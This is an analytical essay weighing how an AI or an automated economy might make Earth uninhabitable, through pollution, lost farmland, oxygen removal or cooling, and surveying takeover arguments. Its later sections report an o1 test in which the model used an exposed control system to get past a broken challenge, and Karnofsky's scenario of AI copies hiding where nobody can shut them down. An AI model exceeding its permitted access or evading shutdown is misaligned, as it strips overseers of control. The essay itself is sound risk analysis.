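In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) suggests that an AI might remove oxygen from the air to reduce corrosion, though he thinks an unforeseen side effect is much more likely to kill us. In an example from Stuart Russell, retold in *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, people ask an AI to make the oceans less acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that does so but uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen.

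The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg of oxygen, and whatever removes it has to combine with it. Each kilogram of oxygen turns about 2.3 kg of iron into rust, so removing a third of the oxygen would take:

- oxygen removed: 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg ÷ 3 = 4 × 10¹⁷ kg
- iron needed: 4 × 10¹⁷ kg × 2.3 = 9 × 10¹⁷ kg
- time at present steel output: 9 × 10¹⁷ kg ÷ 1.9 × 10¹² kg a year = about 500,000 years

Even then, people at sea level would have as much oxygen as they now get at 3,300 metres, an altitude at which millions live. If the air lost a quarter of its oxygen, as in Russell's example, breathing on the coast would be roughly like breathing in Mexico City. An AI would have to remove half the oxygen to reach the minimum that Burtscher and colleagues give for permanent residence. That would mean rusting about 750,000 years' worth of steel at today's rate of production.

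Rusting steel would remove hardly any oxygen from the air, because most iron ore is already oxidised. Steelmakers strip oxygen out of the ore, and the steel takes the same amount back when it rusts, so the only net change comes from any coal burned in the process. An AI would instead need iron that had not fully oxidised, such as the iron in volcanic rock, and would have to crush enough basalt to cover all the world's land to a depth of roughly 80 metres.

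An AI that did this quickly would also release a great deal of heat. Rusting releases about 17 million joules for each kilogram of oxygen, or 7 × 10²⁴ joules for a third of the atmosphere's supply. That is more than the heat needed to warm the Earth's surface by 12 °C. Over ten years, the process would release heat at about 1,100 times the rate of present energy use, and the heat would endanger people long before the loss of oxygen did.

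Ordinary industry does not threaten the supply of oxygen in the air. Pearls and Irritations' *Stealing the breath of life*, an opinion column that treats the decline as alarming, puts the present loss at about four parts per million a year. At that rate, losing a third of the oxygen would take some 17,000 years. Fossil fuels would run out first, since burning all the coal, oil and gas in the ground would use up only about 4% of the oxygen. If every plant on Earth died and rotted, that would use up less than 1%, so people would starve before they ran short of oxygen. Scientists today are worried about oxygen loss in water. UC San Diego's *Underwater Oxygen Loss Threatens Earth's Stability, Researchers Warn* describes a review of falling oxygen levels in oceans, rivers and lakes, which endanger fish and other aquatic life.

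In 1923 the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall pointed out that nitrogen, oxygen and water could in principle react to turn the oceans into dilute nitric acid. These ingredients are already in the air and sea, so an AI would need only a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Nobody knows of one that could do this in the open sea, and evolution does not seem to have produced one in billions of years.

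### When organisms remade the air

Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air contained almost no free oxygen. Cyanobacteria, microbes that get their energy from sunlight, released oxygen as waste, and it eventually built up in the atmosphere. Geologists call this the Great Oxidation Event. The oxygen was probably poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time.

Plants later did something similar. According to *Earth 2020*, when they spread over the land about 350 million years ago, their roots broke up rock, which then absorbed so much carbon dioxide that the planet entered an ice age. The process also washed phosphorus into the sea, where it fed algae. The deep ocean lost its oxygen, and many creatures there died out.

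These are better precedents for Tallinn's argument than his gorillas, since the air or water itself became deadly to other living things without anything intending it. Cyanobacteria also copied themselves and ran on sunlight, like the industry he fears. But rapid copying does not guarantee a rapid change in the air. Cyanobacteria can double in number within a day, yet their oxygen probably took hundreds of millions of years to build up, because dissolved iron and volcanic gases kept absorbing it.

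### Pollution

A gas can trap heat, poison people or destroy ozone even when it makes up a tiny share of the air. Polluting the atmosphere therefore takes much less material than removing its oxygen.

Burning all the world's fossil fuels would produce roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon dioxide. If half of it stayed in the air, the concentration would rise from 0.043% to about 0.37%. This is about three doublings, and at 3 °C per doubling, the planet would warm by about 9 °C. An industry using 10¹⁵ watts could burn all that fuel in 20 years, while its waste heat alone would eventually warm the Earth by only about 1.6 °C. Waste heat alone would make much of the tropics dangerous only at about eight times the energy use at which carbon dioxide could do so. However, most of this fuel is in deposits that nobody can mine profitably today, and an AI might have better sources of energy.

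Chip factories use greenhouse gases such as nitrogen trifluoride and sulphur hexafluoride. Over a century, a kilogram of either warms the Earth about as much as 17,000 to 25,000 kg of carbon dioxide. A few billion tonnes of a mixture of such gases could warm the planet by around 12 °C. Mining enough fluorine to make them would take several centuries at the present rate, but an industry 50 times larger could do it in about a decade. Most of the gas would also have to escape into the air, whereas today's factories use up or destroy much of it.

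Poisoning the whole atmosphere would be harder. Carbon monoxide can kill people within hours at about 0.1% of the air. Reaching that level everywhere would take 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and natural reactions would remove most of it within a few months. Other toxic gases, such as sulphur dioxide, wash out in days or weeks. Mining and manufacturing without human limits would more likely ruin the air, rivers and soil around them. LSE's *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment?* reports that environmental damage from mining minerals for AI hardware is already increasing. Such pollution could kill a great many people, but it could kill everyone only if the industry spread nearly everywhere.

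### Cooling the planet for computing

Tallinn's own example was a colder Earth, and it has some basis in physics. When a computer erases a bit, it sets it to zero whether it was a zero or a one before, and so loses the record of which it was. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 K. In *Slysh haloes*, a paper on where astronomers might find the computers of alien civilisations, Garrett (2026) points out that a machine working near this limit could do thirty times as many operations per joule at 10 K as at 300 K.

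But a machine cannot get this saving by sitting in a refrigerator. Even a perfect refrigerator needs work to move heat Q from a computer at temperature T to warmer surroundings at temperature Tₐ:

work = Q × (Tₐ − T) / T

If Q is the minimum heat, kT ln 2, then the heat and the refrigerator's work add up to kTₐ ln 2, which is the energy the computer would have needed at the temperature of its surroundings. At 10 K in a 300 K room, an ideal refrigerator uses 29 joules of work for each joule of heat it removes, which cancels the thirtyfold saving, and real refrigerators use more.

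Today's chips use so much more than the minimum energy that running them colder would not bring the saving. According to *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019), conventional chips use nearly the same energy at any temperature at which they work. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that chips spent more energy moving data than computing with it. Superconducting circuits could benefit more from the cold.

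An AI with such circuits could avoid using energy for refrigeration by cooling the surroundings too, hence the idea of a frozen Earth. But the heat a planet radiates is proportional to T⁴, while the minimum heat per erased bit is proportional to T. The maximum number of bits that computers across the planet could erase each second is therefore proportional to T³. If the AI halved the Earth's temperature in kelvins, the minimum energy per erasure would halve, but the planet could support only an eighth as many erasures per second. A colder Earth would suit an AI that was short of energy and could compute slowly, while one that wanted as much computing as possible on this planet would do better with a warmer Earth, as long as its machines could tolerate the heat.

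Blocking the Sun would not be enough to cool the Earth close to absolute zero. About 47 terawatts of heat flow out of the Earth's interior, enough to keep the surface at roughly 36 K in permanent darkness. At that temperature, the planet could radiate only this interior heat, so any heat from computers would make it warmer. To reach even 36 K, an AI would need a shade as wide as the Earth.

The outer solar system is already cold. By Garrett's figures, an object at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at 28 K without refrigeration. Sunlight is weak there, and a computer at 12 K would need about 425 square metres of radiator for each watt. Garrett also discusses the opposite view, that a civilisation short of building material would do best to put hot machines close to its star. On either view, an AI that wanted ideal conditions for computing would probably do better to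 leave the Earth than to freeze it.

### Which changes are credible

The table ranks the changes from most to least plausible as a way for an AI to make the Earth uninhabitable.

| Change | What it would take | Speed | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | All fossil fuels, or a few billion tonnes of fluorine gases | Decades, with an industry 50 times the present size | Credible as a side effect |
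| Solar panels on land | A fifth of all land for each 10¹⁵ watts | As fast as the AI could build them | Credible, mainly through the loss of farmland |
| Shade from space | Panels nearly the size of Antarctica, kept in line with the Sun | Famine within years | Possible, but unlikely unless deliberate |
| Loss of oxygen | Iron equal to 750,000 years of steel output, to remove half | Almost 2,000 years, with an industry 400 times the present size | An illustration |
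| Earth near absolute zero | A shade as wide as the planet | Crops would die within weeks, but the oceans would take over a century to freeze | An illustration |

Waste heat would become lethal at about 400 times present energy use. An industry that kept growing would reach the first two dangers well before that point, and people would die before the oxygen ran out.

The ranking covers only changes that somebody has thought of, and Tegmark expects the fatal one to be something we cannot predict. Chlorofluorocarbons support his point. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and nobody worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Factories were then making only about a million tonnes of them a year, less than a thousandth of today's steel output.

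## How an economy run for machines could crowd people out

Industry could grow until people can no longer live alongside it, even if no AI took control. Competing companies could build mines, factories and solar farms for profit, each replacing its workers with cheaper machines, without anyone planning the overall result. Tallinn described this scenario in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an interview recorded in late April 2026.

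### Companies without people

Tallinn asks listeners to imagine an AI company that automates its own work. It fires people as they become bottlenecks, eventually replaces its chief executive, and keeps developing AI with no humans left. As other companies do the same, robots build the data centres and guard them in place of human police and soldiers. The economy shifts from serving people to serving AI. Data centres take land from farms because machines do not need food, and people might then starve. Tallinn also sees a feedback loop in which the economy caters less to people as more of them lose their jobs.

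The turning point is AI that can sustain itself. Tallinn argues that people can still switch AI off only because it cannot yet build and maintain its own infrastructure. He compares pulling the plug on a self-sustaining AI to pulling the plug on COVID, which is still spreading despite governments' efforts to stop it. Such an AI might not even need an economy, just as grass doesn't need one to grow.

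Tallinn told Manifold that this scenario is fairly easy to understand but probably not very likely, because it includes too many steps. If it had six steps, each with an 80% chance of following the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 26% chance. He also said that people can resist economic pressure. Companies could probably have made money from human cloning, for example, but nobody built that industry.

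### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, who wrote the human fragility argument with Krueger, had already told a longer version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He imagines software that advises managers on how to make more money. Managers find they can leave most decisions to it, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and power begin to trade mainly with one another and with robot factories, until they need nothing from anyone else. He calls this network the production web.

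For some years, people have plenty of cheap goods. Then the companies no longer need to please them, and "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines" gradually run out. Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Losing farmland and drinking water is plausible, but removing the oxygen would take far too long.

Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, companies automate their managers first, in another their engineers, and in the third the banks and regulators adapt instead of being left behind. All three end the same way because competition keeps pushing companies to automate. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Similarly, if a government shut down one dangerous company, a competitor would take over its business.

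The law does not stop the process in Critch's story because the main test in American competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. By the time people want to shut down this web of companies, they would have to fight a civil war against it and everyone who depends on it.

The weakest part of the story is the step where companies stop serving people. A fully automated company that obeyed its shareholders would still produce what they wanted, including food. Critch avoids this problem by supposing that training has given the companies' software opaque goals that only roughly match anyone's wishes. His story therefore still depends on misaligned AI, as the standard argument does, but the misalignment is spread across many companies.

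Critch later dropped that requirement in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), which describes "industrial dehumanization", in which machines take over enough industries to run an economy without people. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner, because some owners would accept human extinction. Critch calls this attitude successionism and expects 1 to 10% of people to tolerate the process. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, already feel this way. Tallinn guessed 10 or 15% at the big laboratories, but his guess is not independent, since Critch describes him as a cofounder.

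Critch puts the chance of extinction from an early loss of control at 35%, and from industrial dehumanization at a further 50%, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These are personal judgements, and he shows no calculation. He wants to keep industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, strong enough to defend human interests.

Readers raised two good objections in the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. One reader asked how these industries could keep their political influence once people had no economic or military power. Critch agreed that they could not, and said that people must therefore keep some power over the machines. Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. A small minority could get its way only if the majority failed to see the danger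 or to agree on a response.

### Losing the power to bargain

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the paper argues, institutions lose a reason to look after people. This argument does not depend on successionists or on a sudden change in the companies' behaviour.

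Wages may rise for a while, because people still do the tasks that AI cannot, and then collapse once AI can do those too. Businesses run by AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials until people cannot afford necessities. Governments might not correct this, because a state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do, and has less reason to protect their incomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain of events and concludes that managing this risk would consist in large part of making sure that people's basic needs are met.

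Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe with little opposition, although people have often fought over new technology. People also act on what they expect. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise cause an upheaval long before AI itself did. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

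His objection is a reason to think a smooth slide less likely, but it leaves open who would win the conflict. That would depend heavily on timing. Workers can strike effectively only while employers need them, and a revolt is more likely to succeed against human soldiers, who may refuse to shoot, than against Tallinn's robot guards.

### An auction for farmland

An invented example shows how rising bids and falling wages could combine to cause hunger. Suppose that one hectare of farmland feeds ten people, and that landowners rent to the highest bidder each year. Growing one person's food costs $300 a year for seed, fuel and machinery, plus a tenth of the rent on a hectare:

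yearly cost of food = $300 + rent ÷ 10

In this scenario, machine users want the land for solar panels to power their computers. They would take every hectare at the price they offer, so farmers have to match it. The offer starts at $2,500 a hectare in rent, which is roughly what American solar developers often pay now and about six times the average rent for cropland, and it doubles every five years. Wages rise for five years and then halve every five years.

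| Year | Yearly wage | Machine users' bid per hectare | Yearly cost of food | Share of wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $550 | 6% |
| 5 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $800 | 7% |
| 10 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $1,300 | 22% |
| 15 | $3,000 | $20,000 | $2,300 | 77% |
| 20 | $1,500 | $40,000 | $4,300 | 287% |

In year 5, most people would feel richer. Food would take half of the wage soon after year 13 and all of it by about year 16. People also have to pay for housing, water and medicine, so many would go hungry well before year 16. Farmers would then lose their customers and, soon afterwards, their land.

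Either trend alone would be enough, but it would take longer. If wages stayed at $12,000 while the bids kept doubling, food would cost half of the wage in about year 23. If the bids stopped at $5,000 while wages kept halving, food would reach that share in about year 20.

People have starved before because they were priced out of food. Two or three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the main cause was that wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice and the wages of farm labourers had not kept up. He did not think a shortage of food was the main cause, because the harvest had been only a little below normal. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but few deny that many of the victims could not afford food that was for sale.

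### The economists' replies

Many economists would first respond to this concern by pointing to comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because time spent making one product can't be spent making another. Similarly, an AI that outperformed people at every job would still have a limited number of robots and computers, so it could gain by leaving some jobs to people.

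Tallinn answers that people do not trade with ants or rabbits, because we don't need anything from their economy. The comparison is not quite fair, since nobody can explain to an ant what needs doing, but an AI could easily explain it to a person. The more serious problem is that comparative advantage implies people could find work at some wage, but that wage might not buy food. If a robot can do a job for $1,000 a year, an employer has no financial reason to pay a person more than that, and in year 15 of the example food costs $2,300. Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but a tractor could usually do it for less than the cost of keeping the horse.

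Unlike horses, people can own things, and rising rents make landowners richer. In the example, anyone who owned a tenth of a hectare would collect $4,000 in rent in year 20 and pay $4,300 for food. Whatever happened to rents, that person would need only $300 a year from other sources. The world has about 0.19 hectares of cropland per person, so dividing it equally would protect everybody. Owning shares in AI companies could also protect people.

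But most people own little land and few shares. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183* (2023), the systems theorist Forrest Landry recalled the textile workers whom machines displaced in the early nineteenth century. The profits went to the factory owners. Jim Rutt, the host, replied that society could own the machines in common. He said communist planners failed partly because they could not work out what to produce and for whom, a problem AI might be able to solve. Owners would also need real control, because shareholders' votes might change nothing in companies run entirely by AI.

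Governments could also tax the machines' users. In year 20, a 50% tax on the rent from all cropland would raise about $3,800 per person, enough to cover most of the cost of food. A government that still answered to voters would have a strong reason to collect it. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved much of its oil income for its citizens. This suggests that Kulveit and colleagues' warning about states funded by AI applies mainly to countries where voters already have little power, or lose it before the money arrives.

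Property law is a less reliable protection. An AI cannot own land today, but companies can, so machines could take over the fields without any change in the law. Property law also lets a landowner rent to the highest bidder and gives a hungry person no right to the crop. Planning law could reserve land for farming. Critch expects countries to relax such rules to attract business, but humanity could survive even if some did. One large country that protected its farmland could feed its own people, as long as industry elsewhere did not ruin its climate or invade it.

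None of these measures would work automatically. Still, they mean that people would starve only if machines became very productive and politics also failed nearly everywhere.

### Landry's claim of inevitability

Taxes and planning laws work only if somebody can still direct the machines. Landry argues that nobody could do so for long, not even the AI itself. His theory, summarized in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, is that evolutionary pressure will change AI so that it expands until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. A substrate is the material a thing is made of, which is silicon and metal for machines and living cells for us. The theory holds that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem could be compatible with life, and that the only safe course is therefore never to build one.

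Landry told The Jim Rutt Show that making machine parts takes temperatures of 500 to 1,500 °C, while computers run best in colder and drier conditions than people like. He concludes that the conditions that favour machines are hostile to life. He also thinks people will drop out of the economy, because machines are already stronger than people and are starting to compete with them in intelligence. Nobody would then be left to restrain the machines. He expects the damage to appear over a hundred years or more.

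*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out the argument in nine steps, which come down to five claims:

1. A self-sustaining AI consists of many parts that it keeps repairing, copying and replacing, and some of them will change in ways that it cannot foresee.
2. Parts that happen to cause more of their own kind to be built will become more common, whatever the AI was originally meant to do.
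3. No control system can be good enough to stop this.
4. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
5. Machines will win the competition between them.

The process resembles cancer, in which cells that multiply too fast can kill an animal that has every reason to stop them.

The claim about control is crucial, but none of these writings proves it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* omits the proof. Several commenters called this claim the crux, and one asked for a link to a proof. A supporter replied that readers first needed to spend time understanding the argument's structure. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a longer post in favor of the theory, also omits the formal reasoning.

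Even if perfect control is impossible, faults will not necessarily take over. Suppose a faulty part causes two copies of itself to be made in each round of manufacturing, and inspection removes each copy with probability p. Each faulty part then leaves an average of 2 × (1 − p) successors. If inspection catches 90% of the copies, the average is 0.2 and the fault soon dies out. If it catches only 40%, the average is 1.2 and the fault tends to spread. To stop the fault, inspection has to catch just over half of the copies.

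In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt defends Landry against a similar objection. A commenter had suggested that copies of an AI could check one another's software and shut down any that had changed. Remmelt replied that such checks can correct a flipped bit but not a subtle fault in how thousands of machines interact. He also argued that inspection removes the faults it can detect and leaves the others to spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. In the example, p would then fall over time. That might well happen, but the outcome would depend on whether inspection improved faster than the faults evolved to evade it, and Remmelt offers no measurements to settle this.

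The claim about incompatible conditions is also weaker than it looks. Steelworks can run furnaces at 1,500 °C beside cities because most of the heat stays inside. Remmelt himself accepts that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures than people do. Machines would therefore not need to change a climate that suits us. Any pressure to change it would have to come from growth in the number of machines, which would use more land, energy and materials and cause more pollution.

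Remmelt reports Landry's estimate that the process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Machine parts can be copied in days or months, and software can be reused immediately, so this kind of selection could certainly be faster than biological evolution. But these facts aren't enough to derive a figure of 500 years or any other.

Landry has therefore not shown that the outcome is inevitable, but a weaker version of his argument is plausible. Where many machines compete and copy themselves, those that expand fastest will tend to become more common, so designers cannot assume that an AI's original goals will last for centuries.

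### What data centres take today

Rutt doubted that computing would ever need much land. He guessed that all the world's data centres would fit in 1,000 square miles (2,600 square kilometres) and pointed out that farming has done far more damage to nature. Landry replied that pollution from mines and factories spreads well beyond their sites.

Even Rutt's guess is probably too high. Meta is building a data centre on about 9 square kilometres of former farmland in Louisiana and expects it to draw at least 2 gigawatts. At that density, all the world's data centres, which used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, would cover about 250 square kilometres, compared with about 16 million square kilometres of cropland worldwide.

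Supplying the power takes more room. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, including the gaps between panels, so running every data centre on solar power would take about 5,500 square kilometres, an area equal to 0.03% of the world's cropland. In the auction example, people need about half of the available cropland. For solar farms to take the other half, data centres' electricity use would have to double between ten and eleven times. This would take about 46 years at 2025's growth rate of 17%, or 18 years at the 50% rate of AI-focused data centres. By then, data centres would use about four times as much energy as humanity now uses for everything. Solar farms could also be built in deserts before they took any cropland.

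Data-centre developers already outbid farmers for some sites. American cropland sold for an average of about $5,800 an acre in 2025, while developers paid an average of about $244,000 an acre for large data-centre sites in 2024. These prices have hardly affected the food supply because developers want so little land.

Competition for electricity has gone further. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 American states, holds auctions to ensure it will have enough power stations. The price for the year beginning in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected demand from data centres. Households pay part of this through their bills, so data centres are already making a necessity more expensive for people. But the industry remains vulnerable to human politics. Tallinn told Manifold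 that the war in Iran had disrupted data centre construction in the Middle East and the energy supplies that data centres and chip factories need.

Water shortages are mostly local, so a large data centre can strain a dry town's supply even though data centres nationally use far less water than farms. American data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, less than the country's farms use for irrigation in four hours. Including the water used to generate the data centres' electricity raises this to about two days of irrigation.

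People have also resisted, as Jedlička would expect. The research group Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data center projects in the second quarter of 2025. Most of the opponents were worried about noise, bills and water rather than extinction.

Growing fuel for cars has taken far more farmland from food production than building data centres has. American farmers grow maize for ethanol fuel on roughly 120,000 square kilometres, nearly 500 times the area of all the data centres. Food prices rose sharply around the world in 2007 and 2008, and people rioted in several poor countries. Economists still disagree about how much ethanol contributed to the price rise. Motorists outbid the hungry partly because American law required refiners to blend ethanol into petrol.

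## Whether a powerful AI would leave humans a habitable Earth

Tallinn's fifth premise is that everyone would be either unable or unwilling to prevent a fatal change to the environment. Governments can tax machines and reserve land for farming only while they have power over whoever runs the machines. If governments lost that power, the AI might be the only party that could keep the Earth habitable.

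### Killing people before the climate does

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe people out. It might kill them deliberately because they were rivals. Even if it had nothing to fear from them, its machines could multiply so quickly that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

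Machines could overheat the Earth within a few months only if energy use grew extremely fast. Warming the surface by 12 °C takes about 5.7 × 10²⁴ joules. If energy use doubled every week from its present level, machines would release that much heat in about 18 weeks. If it doubled every year, they would need more than 12 years. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, but nobody has built a factory that can copy itself.

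Over 12 years, people would have time to notice and fight back, which would give the AI a reason to disarm or kill them first. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all indefinitely. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that a superintelligence could maintain several AI guards for every person, using few resources compared with those needed to feed that person.

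Both could be right about different AIs. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, argued in the same discussion that a weak AI might have no safe way to take over except by killing most people, whereas a very powerful one would have little need to. If he is right, deliberate killing is the more likely danger from an AI that can only just take over, while environmental damage is the more likely danger from one strong enough to ignore us.

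People would usually lose control to AI before the planet became unfit for them. The main exception is the economic route, in which people sell their land and hand over their jobs without a fight. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could take control without being superintelligent. He estimates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and find places to run where nobody could shut them down.

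Whether anyone survived could still depend on the environment. In one forecasting tournament, which defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, some participants doubted that AI could kill that many people, because large populations live in remote and harsh places. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* answers that an AI would not have to search for these people. If its industry kept growing, the side effects would eventually reach those who had escaped a war or a plague.

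In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of all people would die on average across the possible outcomes. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to the takeover itself, and about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people.

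On these figures, side effects are the main cause of extinction, as Tallinn's argument requires. But Greenblatt counts more than a ruined climate as a side effect. He also includes taking the planet apart and killing people who are slightly in the way. He calls the notes low-effort, and his estimates have changed. In an earlier comment, he put the chance that nobody would survive a takeover at about a third.

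One commenter on the notes thought Greenblatt had given too much weight to outcomes in which industry kills billions and the rest live on. The commenter argued that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would resist desperately, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to kill everyone left. This commenter expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover, on average. The objection is stronger if the takeover leaves people with armies than if the AI has already disarmed everyone.

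### A hole in the shell

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly not spare us. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and everyone dies. They don't claim complete certainty, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

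Optimists often reply that the Solar System is so large that an AI could leave the Earth alone. The share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave the Earth its daylight by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

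In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answered the argument that an AI would spare Earth's sunlight because it is such a small fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, but that doesn't mean he will send $77 to anyone who asks. People couldn't expect to buy the sunlight either. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can get biscuits more cheaply elsewhere. Likewise, an AI could get more of what it wanted by using the sunlight than by trading it to us.

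The gap would have to be larger than Yudkowsky's fraction, because light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole disc. If the collectors were halfway between the Sun and the Earth, a gap that let all this light through would take up about five millionths of the shell. More collectors behind the gap could catch most of the light that missed the Earth. The gap would also have to follow the Earth round its orbit. If the AI could not move collectors out of the way, it would have to leave a whole ring open, about 0.5% of the shell.

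These complications hardly affect the dispute, since an AI that wants people to live would readily give up even 0.5%, and one that does not care would not. Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that the size of the Solar System will save us. Arnault could spend $77 on a special biscuit, but in Yudkowsky's view whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI might want people to live, which is a different claim from the one Yudkowsky refutes.

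Yudkowsky expects at least one AI to take all the sunlight instead of a few gigawatts, because companies want AI that solves hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. He gives the example of a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program to get a secret, but the program had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the secret. He thinks that if a company built an AI that settled for one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another.

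This is a good reason to expect ambitious AI, but o1 was persistent at a task that somebody had given it. We can't infer from persistence what a system would leave alone while it worked. Many ambitious people, for example, build large companies and also give money to wildlife charities.

### Slight concern for people

In an exchange reproduced in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024), Christiano bases his argument for slight concern on humans, the one highly intelligent species we know. He argues that humans would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on satisfying the wishes of weaker creatures. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting animals. Anyone confident that an AI would not spend even a trillionth must therefore expect it to be at least a million times less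 kind than humans are.

As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky's argument is that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived among relatives, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI has a different history, so on this view it will almost certainly lack kindness. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds will have their own causes. For example, developers train AI to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and reward it for being helpful to them. He finds one opposing argument compelling, which is that evolution largely stopped shaping humans once they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness reduced the AI's reward, the training would eventually remove that kindness.

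Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could care about us and still do nothing we would welcome. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they point out that people who love nature might still rid it of agonising parasites. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them. It might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or give all animals nearly equal weight and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

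Christiano thinks this makes caring sound harder than it is. He says people who are trying to help a weaker group normally ask what it wants and stop if it objects, and that this would be enough to avoid killing everyone. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, doubts that a mind would keep this habit if it thought about it for long enough, because it might see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. The discussion moved Soares slightly towards Christiano's position. He came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them.

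Almost all of this debate is about what would happen to people, which is a separate question from whether the Earth would stay habitable. An AI that ran the planet for nematodes would need to keep liquid water and mild temperatures, so some humans might manage to live there. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared about humans could still boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, while preserving people only as software might take about a trillionth.

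Growing food under lamps for everyone alive would take about 8 × 10¹³ watts, roughly 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted to keep us alive using as few resources as possible would put us indoors and use the rest of the sunlight for its own purposes. The Earth would stay habitable only if the AI cared about the planet, or about people's wish to go on living on it.

### What a tiny weight buys

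Whether slight concern is enough also depends on how the AI weighs it against everything else it wants. Suppose an AI gives people a share x of its resources and keeps 1 − x for its own projects. Let w be the weight it puts on people, out of a total of 1. If its goal is linear, each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, and the AI maximises

(1 − w)(1 − x) + wx

Suppose an AI gives weight w to people and 1 − w to another use of the same resources. Moving one unit of resources to people gains w and loses 1 − w. If w is less than a half, every such move is a net loss, so the AI does best by giving people nothing, even though it cares about them.

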